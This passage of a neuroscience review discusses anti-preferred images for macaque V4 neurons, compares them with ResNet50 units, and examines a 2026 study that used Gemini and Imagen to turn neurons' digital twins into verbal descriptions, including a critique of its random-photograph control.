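Gondur and colleagues therefore tested the idea in two monkeys. They used a model of each neuron to pick the images with the highest predicted responses (preferred) and the lowest (anti-preferred) from 500,000 photographs, and showed these in the next recording session. A typical neuron responded more strongly to its preferred images than to 98.5 per cent of random photographs, and more strongly to its anti-preferred images than to only 5.5 per cent. The anti-preferred images also produced less firing than the blank grey screen that followed them, yet they looked as varied and specific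 as the preferred ones.

The contrast with network units depends partly on whether one measures activations or pre-activations. The ResNet50 comparison used activations, which are never negative. Pre-activations can have two tails, and those of the curve unit 3b:379 were lowest for wrongly oriented curves. But when Gondur and colleagues predicted V4 responses with a simple weighted sum, pre-activations did worse than activations. They infer that the network's units pair preferred and anti-preferred features differently from V4 neurons. Predictions improved when they recombined the channels before setting negative values to zero, which allowed new pairings.

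A V4 neuron's anti-preferred feature is also hard to guess from its preferred one. An ideal orientation-tuned neuron responds least to the orientation at right angles to its preferred one, but V4 neurons with similar preferred images rarely had similar anti-preferred ones. Looking only at the images that produce the strongest responses therefore misses part of the tuning. When Gondur and colleagues trained small networks to imitate their V4 models using fewer than 5,000 photographs, a mixture of preferred and anti-preferred images worked better than random photographs, while preferred images alone worked worse.

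In a task like the one Zimmermann and colleagues used, volunteers chose which of two photographs would excite a V4 model more. They did best after seeing examples of both preferred and anti-preferred images. For ResNet50 units, adding anti-preferred examples made little difference.

*Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* (2026) plots a response landscape for each V4 neuron. The axes are an image's similarity to the neuron's least activating image and to its most activating image, and a heat map shows the predicted responses to about 200,000 rendered images. For one sparse neuron, which responded strongly to only a few images, the response changed mainly with similarity to the most activating image. For a neuron with more evenly spread responses, it changed with both similarities. Unlike the axes from a generator search, these axes have a clear meaning,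 but they don't show which features of the least or most activating image are responsible.

### Turning a digital twin into a description

A digital twin can predict a neuron's response to any image, but a person can't easily read the neuron's preferences from the twin's weights. In *Letting the Neural Code Speak* (May 2026), Lad, Franke and colleagues tried to summarise these preferences in a few sentences, using twins of 438 neurons in macaque V1 and 205 in V4.

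For each neuron, they ranked 1.2 million ImageNet photographs by predicted response and took the 15 highest. If the neuron's responses weren't too sparse, they also took the 15 lowest. Google's language model Gemini 3.0 Pro described each photograph in detail, then summarised the descriptions in a short hypothesis about what excites or suppresses the neuron. One V4 hypothesis described a prominent, high-contrast, eye-like feature.

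To test a hypothesis, Lad and colleagues had Gemini turn it into prompts for the image generator Imagen 4.0 and ran the resulting images through the twin. The descriptions often did not specify a feature's position or size, so they also used a program to try shifting, rotating and resizing each image. As a control, they did the same with random photographs. The table gives the share of neurons for which an image reached the stated part of the response range for natural photographs.

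| Area and hypothesis | Target | From the description | Random photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| V4, exciting | Top 5% | 96.1% | 8.8% |
| V4, exciting | Top 1% | 84.4% | 0.0% |
| V4, suppressing | Bottom 5% | 97.6% | 13.3% |
| V1, exciting | Top 5% | 96.1% | 8.1% |
| V1, suppressing | Bottom 5% | 56.6% | 23.5% |

The figures in the third column are based on the best image for each neuron. Those for random photographs seem too low to have been counted in the same way, because the best of just ten would reach the top 5 per cent for about 40 per cent of neurons, even without shifting or rotating. Some of the gap may come from this difference in counting. But it would take about 185 random photographs per neuron to reach the top 1 per cent as often as the V4 descriptions did, so the descriptions probably contain real information about the neurons.

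All the responses in this test were predictions. The twins covered only neurons whose responses they could predict reasonably well, which was 84 per cent of those recorded in V1 and 52 per cent in V4. Lad and colleagues warn that the training data for the language model, the image generator and the V4 twin all overlapped with ImageNet, so their outputs may agree for reasons unrelated to the neurons. They consider tests in living animals an essential next step.

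A description also may not capture the whole landscape, even if images generated from it produce extreme responses. For example, the images generated for the eye-like hypothesis didn't fully reflect the neuron's tolerance for different background colours. A more demanding test would have people or a language model use the description to rank new photographs, including ones that produce moderate responses, and then compare the ranking with the neuron's responses.

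The weak result for suppression in V1 may be partly due to describing the stimuli in words. Lad and colleagues suggest that precise orientations and spatial frequencies are hard to express in words and hard for an image generator to produce from a prompt. A grating sweep controls orientation and spatial frequency directly, in arbitrarily small steps.
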